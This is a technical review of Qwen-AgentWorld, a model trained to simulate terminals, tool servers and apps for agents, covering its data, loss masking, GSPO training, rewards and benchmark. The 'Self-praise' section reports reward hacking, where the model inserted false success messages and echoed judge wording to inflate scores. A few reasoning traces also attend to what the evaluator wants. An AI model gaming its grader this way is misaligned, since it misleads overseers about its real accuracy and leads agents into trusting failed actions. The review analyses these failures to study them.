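The claim about how researchers train agents also has support. In their survey of text simulators, Li and colleagues describe many language agents as "largely reactive". A coding agent, for example, may change a file without simulating how the change will affect the running program. But a model trained as a policy can still know a lot about its environment. Before any agent training, a language model learns to predict huge quantities of text, including commands and the error messages that followed them. On AgentWorldBench, Qwen's general-purpose 397B model scored only about four points below the version with world-model training.

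The weakest step in the argument is from needing a world model to needing training on prediction. The theorem applies to any sufficiently capable agent, however it was trained. If ordinary policy training produces a general agent, that agent will already encode a world model, even without training on prediction. If policy training falls short, the agent may lack an accurate model, but the theorem doesn't show how best to provide one. More practice at varied, long tasks might work, as might training on prediction or a combination of the two. The conference proceedings list the paper as *General agents need world models* (2025), but the alternative title, with "contain" instead of "need", describes the result more accurately. Richens and colleagues also say they proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

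They do conclude, in Qwen's favour, that if an agent has to learn a world model anyway, developers lose one of the main reasons for training without one and might as well tackle the problem directly. Training a world model directly could be more efficient, because a recorded session contains an observation to predict at every turn, while a test of success may provide only one result for the whole session. Qwen also argues, without relying on the theorem, that predicting an environment exercises reasoning, factual knowledge and the handling of long texts, all of which agents use.

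However, Qwen-AgentWorld's training rewards it for reproducing the whole observation, including details that may never affect a decision. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a model only has to capture the properties relevant to its purpose. An agent may need to know that an installation will fail for lack of disk space, but not how the progress bar will look beforehand.

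### Whether prediction can make an agent worse

Qwen makes a further claim about an agent that can predict feedback before it acts: it "can in principle perform no worse than its counterpart lacking such capacity". Qwen cites Richens and colleagues here, but their theorem doesn't compare two such agents. A simpler argument supports the claim better. An agent that can make predictions can also ignore them, so it still has every strategy that was available without them. The best strategy in a larger set is at least as good as the best in a smaller one:

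$$\max_{\pi\,\in\,\Pi_{\text{with}}} V(\pi)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi\,\in\,\Pi_{\text{without}}} V(\pi)$$

$V(\pi)$ is the expected success of a policy, and the two sets contain the policies available with and without predictions. The inequality holds if the agent can ignore its predictions and making them uses no resources. It compares the best policy in each set, which training may not find.

An agent that trusts wrong predictions can do worse than it would without them. Suppose it picks the right one of two repairs 80% of the time without looking ahead. If it instead follows predictions that are right 70% of the time, its success rate falls to 70%. It could avoid this loss by ignoring the predictions, but only if it knew how unreliable they were. Accurate predictions don't guarantee better results either. Most of the agents tested in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*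 (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) did worse on average when they had access to an exact copy of their environment.

Writing out predictions also takes time and fills the context, which can matter when either is limited. When the same model predicts and acts, training it to predict also changes the parameters it uses to choose actions. Skipping the written prediction doesn't restore the earlier parameters, so the agent's original policy may no longer be available.

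Qwen's best defense is that it never meant the claim as a theorem. It introduces the claim with the word "intuitively" and then tests it by training a model on prediction and measuring its performance as an agent. Whether real agents benefit is an empirical question, so the claim depends on those experiments. The most informative comparison would be with an agent given the same amount of ordinary policy training instead of prediction training, because the theorem doesn't rule out that policy training would produce an equally good world model.

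## How the model learns environments: data, continued pre-training and fine-tuning

Developers usually train an agent on recorded sessions by scoring it on the actions and using the observations only as context. This can make a model worse at predicting its environment. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small Qwen3 models on 50,000 recorded terminal sessions, in which observations made up about 45% of the tokens. Training on actions alone left a model worse at predicting terminal output than before, while training on both actions and observations improved its predictions. Imitating good actions is therefore not a reliable way to learn an accurate world model. This supports Qwen's decision to train for prediction directly, by scoring its world model on the observations and using the actions only as context.

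### Where the recordings come from

Qwen collected its more than 10 million trajectories from its own infrastructure, public traces and in-house agent logs.

The infrastructure is the main source of controlled, repeatable data. It includes tool servers, isolated containers for running code, terminal sessions that keep their state, and Android, browser and desktop environments. The system automatically generates tasks for each domain, and agents carry them out from start to finish.

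The public traces include recorded terminal sessions, tool-call logs from open-source agents, and records of code running in repositories. They add rarer behaviour, such as odd shell workflows and unusual error messages from online services. The traces are noisy and often incomplete, so Qwen built a pipeline of specialised agents to fetch, clean and segment them, align them by meaning, and score their quality. A sequence entered the training data only if it passed every stage.

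The in-house logs are sessions that Qwen had already gathered to fine-tune its general-purpose models as agents. They cover all seven domains.

CPT used the infrastructure recordings, the public traces and the specialist texts. SFT and RL used only in-house logs, and the three stages share no data. Qwen put most of its data work into SFT and RL, because RL trains a model on its own outputs and can amplify flaws in the data. The final SFT set has 7,094 trajectories and the RL pool has 92,308, together less than 1% of the 10 million. Almost all the rest must have gone into CPT or been filtered out. Qwen does not break down the 10 million by source or domain, so they could be mostly terminal sessions, with few from phones.

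Qwen states in the model card that the training pipeline includes no outputs from external API services. However, the paper describes tool-server sessions, "collected during the RL data pipeline", in which Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro acted as agents. Qwen used those sessions to write simulation prompts for a separate experiment on training agents, so both statements can be true. But the paper doesn't name the agents whose actions appear in the world model's own training data.

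### From a recording to a prediction problem

Any turn of a recorded session can become a prediction problem, so a 12-turn session contains 12 possible problems. For example, the model might receive the first four exchanges and the fifth action, and have to predict the environment's fifth response.

Qwen is not entirely clear about how many turns of each trajectory it uses. It says that it picks one turn at random from each trajectory for training, but also that the model learns from every turn during continued pre-training. Most likely, the model reads a whole trajectory in one pass during continued pre-training and the loss includes every observation, while in reinforcement learning each trajectory supplies exactly one problem.

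Qwen also filtered out sessions with fewer than two turns, and tool-server and coding sessions in which the agent called a tool missing from the declared list. It removed turns with no action, which came from pauses or from someone narrating a demonstration. In a terminal, however, sending no keys while waiting for a download is a legitimate action, and Qwen doesn't explain how its filter distinguishes such waits from turns with no action.

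Agents often send a garbled request, receive an error and try again. Suppose an agent opens a folder, sends three garbled commands that each return an error, and then creates a file. Deleting the three failed exchanges could break the chain of states that later turns depend on, so Qwen skips them but carries the current state forward to give the next valid turn the correct history. The drawback is that the simulator has fewer examples of how real servers answer garbled requests, and agents practising in it will send some. Qwen doesn't report how many such errors remain in the data.

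Qwen removed the turns in which the screen didn't change because they teach the model to copy the previous screen whatever the agent does. Copying is easy to learn, since one tap often changes only a small part of the screen and a copy is already mostly right. But some actions do nothing, such as tapping a greyed-out button. If the filter removes those turns too, the model trains on few examples of actions without effect, and its simulated apps may respond to actions that should do nothing.

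### The search for prompt templates

Each trajectory also needs a system prompt that sets out the rules of its domain. Qwen automated the writing of these prompts with a method based on autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

An optimiser agent examines sample trajectories and drafts a prompt. The world model uses the draft to predict observations in a set-aside group of recordings, and a judge model scores the predictions against the real outputs. The optimiser then revises the prompt based on the scores and the individual errors. For example, if the predictions kept showing the old folder name after a `cd` command, the optimiser could add a rule about updating the path.

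Qwen ran 12 of these searches in parallel, with ten rounds each. Each search began with an instruction to use a different style, such as a wordy specification, a short checklist or a prompt built around demonstrations. Human reviewers approved all 12 resulting templates, which range from about 30 to 1,100 lines. Qwen used one template for CPT and another for RL. For each SFT example, it picked one of the other ten at random.

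The variety of prompts in SFT should make the model less dependent on one wording, which matters because outside operators may write their own. Qwen published no scores from the searches, so it is unclear how much the 120 rounds improved on a handwritten prompt.

### Continued pre-training and the specialist texts

In CPT, the model predicts each observation token by token, without written reasoning. The loss for one trajectory, which training reduces, is:

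$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t}\sum_{i} m_{t,i}\,\log p_\theta\big(o_{t+1,i}\mid c,\ o_{\le t},\ a_{\le t},\ o_{t+1,<i}\big)$$

Here $o_{t+1,i}$ is token number $i$ of the real observation, and $o_{t+1,<i}$ is the part of the observation before it. The mask $m_{t,i}$ is 1 if the token counts towards the loss and 0 if it doesn't. A token that counts adds 0.01 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.99, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01.

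The model trains on the specialist texts as single-turn examples, with the same kind of loss. They cover law, medicine and the other subjects named earlier, as well as industrial control and manufacturing, current affairs and encyclopedic knowledge. If an agent queries a compliance system about whether a company may transfer customer data abroad, the simulator has to write rules that resemble real law. For a query to a factory's control system about an overheating pump, it has to produce temperature and pressure readings that are physically consistent with each other. Qwen says this knowledge also helps the model simulate specialised systems outside its seven training domains.

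Qwen doesn't disclose how much specialist text it used, the ratio of that text to the trajectories, or how recent the text is. The text's age limits how current a simulated news search can be.

A language model can also use recordings without being trained on them. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compiles recordings into a "worldbook" of formats, examples and rules, which an unmodified model consults as it simulates an environment. Developers can inspect and correct entries in the worldbook, whereas what Qwen-AgentWorld learns from its recordings is spread across billions of parameters.

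### Deciding which observations to learn from

A model learns very little from many responses in tool-use sessions, because the tool mostly repeats its input. Qwen found that these turns add noise to training but couldn't delete them, since later turns depend on them. Instead, it kept them as context and left most of their tokens out of the loss.

To identify such turns, Qwen compares the words of each action with the words of the observation, ignoring capital letters and repeated words. If $A$ is the set of words in the action and $O$ the set in the observation, the four measures are:

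- **Overlap**, $|A\cap O|/|A|$: the share of the action's words that reappear in the observation.
- **Novelty**, $|O\setminus A|/|O|$: the share of the observation's words that were not in the action.
- **Jaccard similarity**, $|A\cap O|/|A\cup O|$: the number of shared words divided by the number of different words in both texts together.
- **Length ratio**, $R$: the number of characters in the observation divided by the number in the action.

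These measures sort turns into seven categories, each with a keep ratio, the fraction of tokens that count towards the loss.

| Category | Rule | Typical case | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Novelty at least 60%, $R>1$ | Reading a file | 100% |
| Expansion | Overlap and novelty at least 50%, $R>1.5$ | Fetching a page with its metadata | 100% |
| Action | Novelty at least 50%, and $R\le 1$ or a short response | Sending an email returns "sent" | 100% |
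| Transform | Novelty below 50%, $R<1$ | A long input returns a status word | 50% |
| Boilerplate | Overlap at least 50%, novelty below 50% | A service repeats the request | 10% |
| Echo | Overlap at least 70%, novelty below 30% | A note-taking tool returns the note | 5% |
| Other | None of the above | | 100% |

Suppose an agent saves a note of 10 different words, and the tool's reply has 12 different words, 9 of them from the note. Overlap is 9/10, or 90%, and novelty is 3/12, or 25%. The turn is an echo, so only 5% of its tokens count. The Jaccard similarity is 9/13, or 69%, but none of the seven rules uses it, and Qwen doesn't explain what it is for.

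Suppose the agent reads a file with a four-word command, and the output has 200 different words, three of them from the command. Overlap is 75%, high enough for an echo, but novelty is 197/200, or 98.5%. The output is also much longer than the command, so the turn counts as retrieval and Qwen keeps all of it. Overlap alone would not have distinguished this turn from an echo, because most of the words in a short command can easily reappear in a long output.

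Under the published rules, some turns fit more than one category, and Qwen gives no order of priority. Every echo also meets the definition of boilerplate, so Qwen must check for echoes first, or no turn would be classed as an echo. Other conflicts are harder to settle. For example, if an action has ten words and a shorter reply consists of eight of them, overlap is 80% and novelty is zero. The turn then qualifies as echo, boilerplate and transform, which have keep ratios of 5%, 10% and 50%. Qwen also doesn't specify whether a ratio of 5% means keeping 5% of the tokens in each echo or all the tokens in 5% of echoes.

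A larger problem is that new words are not always worth learning. The command `uuidgen` prints a random identifier, so its output is 100% novel and Qwen's rules keep every token, although no model could predict them. The rules also treat each turn as a whole. In the recordings used by Zhang and colleagues, every observation began with the header "New Terminal Output:", which a model soon learns to predict. If a long file followed that header, the rules would still keep the whole turn, including the header.

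One advantage of the comparison with only the current action is that the model practices recalling text from earlier in the session, which a simulator needs to do. If an agent writes a file and displays it ten turns later, the contents are new relative to the display command, so they count in full.

Another study provides evidence that the choice of tokens matters. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small agents by RL and added a loss for predicting observations. With RL alone, a 1.5-billion-parameter agent succeeded in 70.0% of tasks in ALFWorld and 60.6% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Adding the ordinary prediction loss lowered these rates to 68.5% and 57.2%, while adding a more selective loss raised them to 77.9% and 68.6%.

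The two losses differ most on unpredictable tokens. For a token with probability $p$, the ordinary loss raises the model's score for that token with a strength of $1-p$, so random product codes get some of the strongest pushes. The loss that Lu and colleagues preferred has a strength of $p(1-p)$, which is 100 times weaker at $p=0.01$. It also excludes tokens to which the model already gives a probability above 0.2.

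Qwen's mask reduces training on text that is too easy to predict, but not on text that is impossible to predict. Lu and colleagues report success rates on ALFWorld and WebShop, which don't measure how accurately a model predicts, so this may matter less for a simulator. Still, their result gives some reason to doubt that Qwen's version of the mask is the best.

### Teaching the model to reason first

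After CPT, the model can apply what it knows only while writing the observation. In SFT, it learns to reason first by working out what the agent is requesting, recalling the relevant state and anticipating the format of the response. Training again uses a next-token prediction loss, on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens.

A real terminal's output contains no reasoning, so Qwen needed another source of reasoning for the model to imitate. It gave 10,250 prediction problems to a general-purpose reasoning model, which wrote three candidate answers to each, with reasoning. A separate judge scored the candidates and compared them in pairs. Qwen kept the best candidate if its score reached a minimum and otherwise discarded the problem. This procedure, called rejection sampling, left 7,094 examples.

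| Domain | Problems | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 1,826 | 1,580 | 86.5% |
| Search | 1,466 | 1,042 | 71.1% |
| MCP | 261 | 179 | 68.6% |
| OS | 1,623 | 1,102 | 67.9% |
| Android | 1,975 | 1,337 | 67.7% |
| SWE | 402 | 249 | 61.9% |
| Web | 2,697 | 1,605 | 59.5% |
| Total | 10,250 | 7,094 | 69.2% |

Tool servers and software engineering together supply only 6% of the final examples. The selection also favours problems that the general-purpose model could already answer well. Supervised fine-tuning can teach Qwen-AgentWorld to reason in the right format, but it probably teaches it little about the environments that the general-purpose model got wrong.

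Qwen names neither the reasoning model nor the judge, and doesn't give the minimum score. The reasoning model was probably one of Qwen's own or an open model that Qwen ran itself, since the disclaimer on the model card indicates that it was not an external service. It is also unclear whether the judge saw the real observation, and whether the finished example contains that observation or the model's prediction of it. If it contains the prediction, a plausible but wrong answer could pass the judge and become a training target.

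### What the reasoning contains

Explicit reasoning can help with cases like the failed web request described earlier. Qwen breaks that prediction into six steps, from the missing Node.js software to the formatter's `JSONDecodeError`, Python's error for invalid JSON.

Written reasoning lets the model record each conclusion and use it in the next step. Without it, the model would have to resolve all six steps before writing the first character of the output. A connection error message would be plausible but wrong, because the agent ran `curl` with the `-s` option, which hides such errors.

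Correct reasoning before a correct answer doesn't prove that the answer depended on the reasoning. Comparing accuracy with the reasoning switched on and off would test this, but Qwen reports no such comparison.

Qwen also analysed 129 of the model's reasoning traces from the four text domains. They contain the interjection "Wait!" 1,347 times, an average of 10.4 per prediction. The average is highest for terminals, at 16.9, and a single software-engineering turn contains 56. After each "Wait!", the model re-examines what it has just written. Some corrections fix factual errors, such as the wrong format for a tool's response, while others concern the limits of what the model can calculate, as with the random numbers discussed earlier.

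Another group concerns what the agent knows or what an evaluator wants. Thinking about the evaluator is questionable in a simulator, because a real terminal's output doesn't depend on who is grading it. The number of interjections is also weak evidence of accuracy, because Qwen doesn't report how often the corrections were right. The traces came from curated demonstrations, so they may not be typical.

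When simulating search, the model also has to avoid revealing the answer in its prompt. In one trace, its reasoning identifies the agent's query as unrelated to the answer and checks that the invented search results won't accidentally give the answer away. Qwen compares this to theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others know. The model could equally well be following its written instruction not to reveal the answer. Qwen doesn't report how often the answer leaks.

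### How much each stage contributes

Qwen published no ablation of CPT or the loss mask, which would have measured the effect of removing one component while leaving everything else the same. The 35B model scored 8.66 points higher on AgentWorldBench than the released Qwen3.5 model of the same size, but that gain is the combined effect of CPT, SFT and RL.

During RL, the 35B model's scores on the five parts of the marking scheme rose by 0.11 to 0.29 on a five-point scale, an average of at most about six points out of 100. If these scores are comparable with those used to measure the 8.66-point gain, CPT and SFT account for at least two or three points of that gain. This is only an estimate, because Qwen-AgentWorld started from the base model, while the comparison model had been through Qwen's general fine-tuning.

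In a separate experiment, Qwen skipped world-model CPT and SFT and applied RL directly to its internal 35B SFT checkpoint, using only terminal data. After 100 steps, this model scored 63.5 on software engineering, close to the finished 35B model's 65.63, and 47.0 on terminals, compared with the finished model's 53.96. RL alone therefore seems to provide much of the benefit for code. The gap on terminals could come from the missing stages, shorter training, or both, since Qwen tracked the finished model over 440 RL steps.

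It therefore remains untested whether a "native" world model is more accurate than one adapted later. Qwen could test this by running the same SFT and RL on two copies of the base model, only one of which had been through world-model CPT.

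## Reinforcement learning for accurate simulation

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate selected answers token by token. This training penalizes a prediction that has the right content in different words, but barely penalizes one wrong digit in a long listing. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents* (2026) lists this focus on wording over meaning as a weakness of fine-tuning for world models, along with sensitivity to poor data and the loss of earlier skills. Qwen's last training stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a whole prediction and a scoring procedure compares it with the real observation.

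### Why observations are awkward to score

In RL for predicting observations, the prompt is usually much longer than the observation, whereas a mathematics problem is usually shorter than its answer. The prompt contains the session up to the chosen turn, often tens of thousands of tokens, while the observation typically has a few hundred to a few thousand. Tool-server sessions in the RL pool average 62,702 tokens and terminal sessions 5,805. According to Qwen, most of the computation therefore goes into reading the prompt. However, its figure for output length covers only the observation, and the reasoning the model writes first can be much longer. Qwen dropped sessions whose history exceeded 128,000 tokens, but the vast majority were within this limit.

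The other difficulty is deciding what counts as correct, because some actions have only one correct output and others have thousands of acceptable ones. Rewarding only exact matches would give zero to almost every plausible listing of an unfamiliar folder, while rewarding plausibility would give credit for plausible but wrong contents of a file the agent wrote itself.

### GSPO

Qwen used an algorithm called GSPO, which its own researchers had published about a year earlier. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, have the model answer each prompt several times and compare the answers with each other. Answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets an advantage:

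$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four predictions of the same terminal output score 15, 17, 19 and 21. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so training makes the last two more likely and the first two less likely. PPO, an older algorithm, needs a second network, about the same size as the model being trained, to estimate how good each answer is. GSPO uses the group's average score instead.

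Only score differences within the group affect training. If all four predictions score 18, the model learns nothing from that prompt. If they score 18, 18, 19 and 19, the advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1, even if the one-point difference is random error in the judge's scoring. Dividing by the standard deviation makes small differences as influential as large ones, so a noisy judge does the most harm when the predictions are almost equally good.

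Developers usually generate a large batch of answers and update the model several times while working through it. The later updates then use answers from a slightly outdated version of the model. GSPO measures how far the model has moved with a ratio:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_i$ is the whole answer, including its reasoning, and $|y_i|$ is the answer's length in tokens. The numerator is the probability the current model assigns to the answer, and the denominator is the probability assigned by the version that wrote it. If each token in an answer has become 0.05% more likely, the ratio is 1.0005. In their experiments, Zheng and colleagues set the upper limit at 1.0004, so a good answer with a higher ratio no longer affects the update.

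GSPO's predecessor, GRPO, calculates a separate ratio for every token. Zheng and colleagues argue that these ratios are mostly noise, which builds up over long answers and can permanently ruin a model. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, because a small update can send the same token to different experts. In a 48-layer Qwen3 model, about 10% of the experts used for a given answer changed after each update, but the probability of the whole answer is steadier than that of any one token.

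Both Qwen-AgentWorld models use a mixture of experts, so GSPO was a natural choice. The published evidence for GSPO comes from mathematics and programming, where models trained with it improved more than models trained with GRPO using the same amount of computation. Qwen doesn't report a similar comparison for predicting observations, or give the group size or limits it used for Qwen-AgentWorld.

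### The reward

A language model acts as the judge. It sees the real observation next to the prediction and gives five scores from 1 to 5, for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. Qwen averages the scores and multiplies by 5, which is the same as adding them up, so the result lies between 5 and 25. For some of the data, a small program also checks whether the prediction is correct, and awards 0 or 25. Qwen combines the two "at 9:1", which most naturally means:

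$$R = 0.9\,J + 0.1\,V$$

$J$ is the judge's total and $V$ the result of the program check.

Suppose the agent displays a file it wrote earlier. The model reproduces the contents correctly but shows the wrong folder in the command prompt that follows. The judge might give 4 for format, 5 for factuality, 3 for consistency, 4 for realism and 4 for quality, for a total of 20. The program checks only the file's contents, so the output passes. The reward is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 25 = 20.5. With the same judge scores and a failed check, it would be 18.

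The check is therefore worth 2.5 points, and each point from the judge is worth 0.9. A prediction that fails the check but gets three more points from the judge scores slightly higher than one that passes.

Qwen doesn't write out this formula, and the ratio in its description could instead refer to the data, with nine judged examples for every one that a program checks. In that case the prediction above would receive either 20 from the judge or 25 from the program, and a failed check would remove the whole reward instead of a tenth of it. Qwen also doesn't specify the reward for examples that have no program. It could be $J$ or $0.9J$, but this makes no difference under GSPO, because the factor is the same for every answer to a prompt and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

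If the judge fails to return a valid score, the reward is 0, lower than the worst score the judge can give. In a group with rewards of 20, 20, 20 and 0, the last prediction gets an advantage of −1.73, so an invalid reply can push the model strongly away from a good prediction. Qwen doesn't report how often the judge failed to return a valid score, or which model it used as the judge during training.

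Qwen calls the programs an "objective anchor" but doesn't explain how it built them. It does explain how it built such programs for a separate evaluation. It picked turns with a predictable outcome, wrote a program for each, and kept only the programs whose results agreed with the judge's labels on real and simulated outputs. It also needed a language model to catch wrong outputs that could pass the programs' checks. If Qwen built its training programs the same way, they depend more on the judge than "anchor" suggests.

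### Collapse when samples share a history

The prompt for a late turn contains nearly everything in the prompts for earlier turns of the same session. RL training quickly collapsed when it included several turns from one session, so the team used only one turn per session.

Qwen relates the collapse to the "Echo Trap" described in *RAGEN* (2025), a study of agents trained by RL on small games. Those agents reasoned in varied ways at first but later repeated fixed phrases. The spread of rewards often shrank before performance dropped. In one run, the spread reached its lowest point around step 70, while the average reward kept rising until step 120. A follow-up, *RAGEN-2* (2026), uses this drop in spread as a warning sign and stops training if the variance of the rewards stays below 10% of its initial level for five iterations in a row.

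Under GSPO, a group of identical answers gives the model nothing to learn from. It is less clear why shared histories would make answers identical. Perhaps many near-copies of one session push the model in the same direction until it gives the same kind of answer everywhere. Qwen offers no explanation and doesn't publish the curves of the failed runs.

The fix leaves most of the data unused. The pool's 92,308 sessions average 13.4 turns each, so they could supply about 1.2 million problems, of which Qwen used one in 13. Spreading each session's turns across distant parts of the training run might have let the team use more of them, but it doesn't report trying this.

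### Two rewards that Qwen rejected

Qwen also tried a pairwise comparison. The judge saw the real observation and two predictions, one from the model being trained and one from its starting checkpoint, and chose the closer prediction. The model received a reward of 1 if its prediction won and 0 otherwise. It improved slowly. The reward didn't distinguish a narrow win from a clear one, and the judge's preference was unstable when both predictions were plausible but worded differently. Under GSPO, the model also stops learning once it beats the starting checkpoint every time, because all its answers then receive the same reward, however far they still are from the real output.

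The other rejected reward was a Turing test, in which a judge decides whether a prediction could have come from a real environment. The model trained with this reward barely learned. Qwen attributes this to a high rate of false negatives, meaning good predictions that the judge rejected. Its explanation implies that the judge compared the prediction with the real output and had to pick the real one. If the two texts are identical, the judge can only guess. Given four perfect predictions, it would reject about two, and GSPO would then train the model away from those two.

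But a reward of 0 or 1 can work. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), by Xiao Yu and colleagues, trains models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to predict observations in a household text game and a customer-service environment. An embedding model turns the predicted and real observations into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The prediction gets a reward of 1 if the lists are close enough and 0 if they aren't. Yu and colleagues found this more robust than a graded reward and less open to manipulation than a language-model judge.

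Unlike the rewards Qwen rejected, Yu and colleagues' reward always gives the same prediction the same score. They also removed about 90% of the examples that a lightly trained model already got right, because those would have produced groups of identical rewards. But similarity of meaning is probably too coarse a measure for a terminal. An embedding model treats two outputs as nearly the same if they differ only in a byte count of 53 or 54, but a simulator has to get the number right. Qwen's five graded scores are a reasonable compromise for an environment where some details must be exact and others need only be plausible.

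### Self-praise

A model trained on a judge's scores can learn to raise those scores without getting better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Qwen-AgentWorld began to insert praise into its simulated outputs, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised its scores without making the simulation more accurate.

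Simulators are particularly vulnerable to this because real software also reports success, so a judge can't simply penalise every success message. False success messages could also lead an agent that practises in the simulator to believe that a failed action had worked.

Qwen took three countermeasures:

- **Program checks.** Praise has no effect on a program that compares values.
- **Sorting the content.** Under the scoring rules described earlier, some content must match the real output exactly, and praise there earns nothing.
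- **Extracting the prediction.** Software passes only the text inside the prediction's tags to the judge, so the judge never sees the model's reasoning.

Each of these changes leaves a gap. The programs cover only part of the data and, on the likelier reading of the formula, account for at most a tenth of the reward. Sorting helps least where the history doesn't determine the output, as with an unfamiliar tool's confirmation message. Extraction stops the model from praising itself in its reasoning, but Qwen's examples of self-praise were inside the predicted observation, which the judge still reads. The team doesn't report how common self-praise was before or after these changes, so it is hard to tell how well they work together.

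### What improved over 440 steps

Qwen scored the 35B model on the five criteria every ten steps during 440 steps of RL. Format and quality reached 90% of their total improvement within about 90 steps, while consistency and realism took about 250. Consistency improved the most, from 2.81 to 3.10, and quality improved the least, by 0.11. Factuality rose from 2.03 to 2.26 but was the lowest of the five throughout.

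According to Qwen, format consists of surface patterns, such as the layout of a command prompt, which RL reinforces quickly, while consistency takes longer to learn because the model has to keep track of what earlier actions changed. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why quality, which measures whether the output is complete and concise, settled as early as format.

Qwen also emphasises that factuality had the largest relative gain, 11.3%, but it started from the lowest score, and consistency gained almost as much, 10.3%. Factuality's final score matters more here, and at 2.26 it is still well below the middle of the scale. RL strengthens answers that the model already produces sometimes. If the model has never learned what a web page contains, none of its attempts will include the right facts, so there are no correct answers to reinforce. More RL of the same kind may therefore do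 little for factuality.

These curves use the same five criteria as the reward, so they measure how well the model learned what Qwen trained it to do. Some of the improvement could come from the model learning to get higher scores from a judge without simulating environments more accurately.

### Training on terminals alone

The terminal-only experiment mentioned earlier tested whether skills learned in one environment carry over to others. It started from Qwen's internal SFT checkpoint. The table compares its results after 100 steps with those of two finished models of the same size. The means are unweighted averages of the four rows.

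| Domain | SFT checkpoint | After terminal-only RL | Released Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen-AgentWorld-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 32.8 | 47.0 | 46.1 | 54.0 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 | 47.6 | 65.6 |
| Search | 20.2 | 32.0 | 26.0 | 36.7 |
| MCP (tool servers) | 53.5 | 58.5 | 57.9 | 64.8 |
| Mean | 39.6 | 50.3 | 44.4 | 55.3 |

Every domain improved, including three that this training did not include. The gain in software engineering is the least surprising, because coding agents also run shell commands. The search score rose by 11.8 points, even though search has little in common with a terminal.

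Qwen concludes that RL strengthens general knowledge of how environments respond, such as how errors spread from one step to the next, and not just the output format of one domain. But the gains appeared within the first ten steps, which leaves little time to learn about environments. The model may instead have learned what the task requires, such as printing raw output at the right length without commentary. This would help in all four domains because the judge applies the same five criteria in each. Scoring these checkpoints with program checks would help separate the two explanations, but Qwen reports only the judge's scores.

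Without any world-model training, the released Qwen3.5 model scores almost as well on terminals and tool servers as the checkpoint did after RL. In those two domains, the experiment's training may have mostly made up for general training that the checkpoint had not yet received. The results in software engineering and search are stronger evidence for RL, because the RL-trained checkpoint beats the released model by 15.9 points in software engineering and 6.0 in search.

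### Does a world model have to be "native"?

This experiment is also the closest Qwen comes to testing its claim for native training. Qwen's model card contrasts native training with "post-hoc adaptation", and the checkpoint trained on terminals is an example of such adaptation. The checkpoint's mean score rose by 10.6 points, about two thirds of the gap between its starting score and the full 35B model's score.

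The full model had longer RL, on all seven domains, as well as world-model CPT, so the remaining five-point gap doesn't measure the value of CPT alone. More RL on search and tool servers would probably have narrowed the gap. The two models also differed in that one started from a base model and the other from a checkpoint already trained to follow instructions.

The training curves suggest that the full model scored about 52 before RL and 56.4 at the end. CPT and SFT had therefore brought a base model to roughly the same score as RL alone brought the ordinary checkpoint, although the scores being compared cover different sets of domains. The benefits of the stages seem to overlap, with RL contributing most when the earlier stages are missing.

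Earlier work also found a benefit from adding RL to fine-tuning. In *RLVR-World* (2025), Jialong Wu and colleagues built web agents that preview several actions in a simulator and carry out the most promising one. The agents did significantly better when the simulator had been trained with RL than when it had only been fine-tuned.

Adapting an existing model with RL looks like a sensible first step for a developer who wants to simulate a terminal or a code repository. Qwen's whole RL pool contains only 34,125 terminal sessions. The case for CPT is stronger where the simulator needs facts the original model lacks, but Qwen hasn't shown that CPT supplies them. Even the full 35B model scores only 36.7 on search.

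## AgentWorldBench: how accuracy is scored, and who wins

The search score of 36.7 comes from AgentWorldBench. Each of its 2,170 problems contains the true record of a session up to some point and the agent's next action. The model being tested predicts what the environment will return, and a judge model compares the prediction with what the real environment returned.

### How Qwen built the test

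Qwen ran agents in real environments on tasks from nine benchmarks and recorded the environments' responses. The benchmarks include Terminal-Bench 1.0 and 2.0 for command-line work, Tool Decathlon for tool servers and OSWorld-Verified for desktops. Five models acted as agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the sessions for Terminal-Bench 1.0 and for one set of software-engineering tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the rest of the text sessions. For phones, websites and desktops, Qwen added three of its own models to get more varied actions.

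Qwen states as a principle that every task comes from an established benchmark and none is self-constructed, but the software-engineering set that Sonnet 4.5 worked on is an in-house Qwen benchmark. This matters a little because software engineering is the largest domain in the test and one of only two that Qwen's model wins.

Qwen also took its training data and test data from separate sources. This should keep the test sessions out of the training data, but the two could still share content, since different sources may include the same popular code repository or website.

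A session can have dozens of turns, so Qwen selected a few from each. In the four text domains, it took the first turn, the last turn and three random turns in between. On the first turn the model has no history, and in real use an error there would carry through the whole session. The last turn has the longest history and depends most on what happened earlier. For phones, websites and desktops, Qwen picked harder turns because many steps, such as typing into a box, are trivial to predict. It then kept a random half of all the selected turns.

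Long and colleagues tested their worldbook system on four of the seven domains. They counted 354 terminal predictions from 76 sessions and 472 software-engineering predictions from 99 sessions. That is nearly five per session, so the random halving must have removed mostly whole sessions. Because predictions from the same session share much of their history, the 354 terminal predictions carry less information than 354 unrelated ones would.

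### What the judge compares

The judge gives each prediction five marks from 1 to 5:

| Dimension | What earns a high mark |
|---|---|
| Format | The layout follows the conventions of the environment, such as valid JSON or the right command prompt |
| Factuality | File contents, search results and other stated facts are correct |
| Consistency | The output agrees with itself and with earlier turns |
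| Realism | The response has the type, style and range of values that the real system showed |
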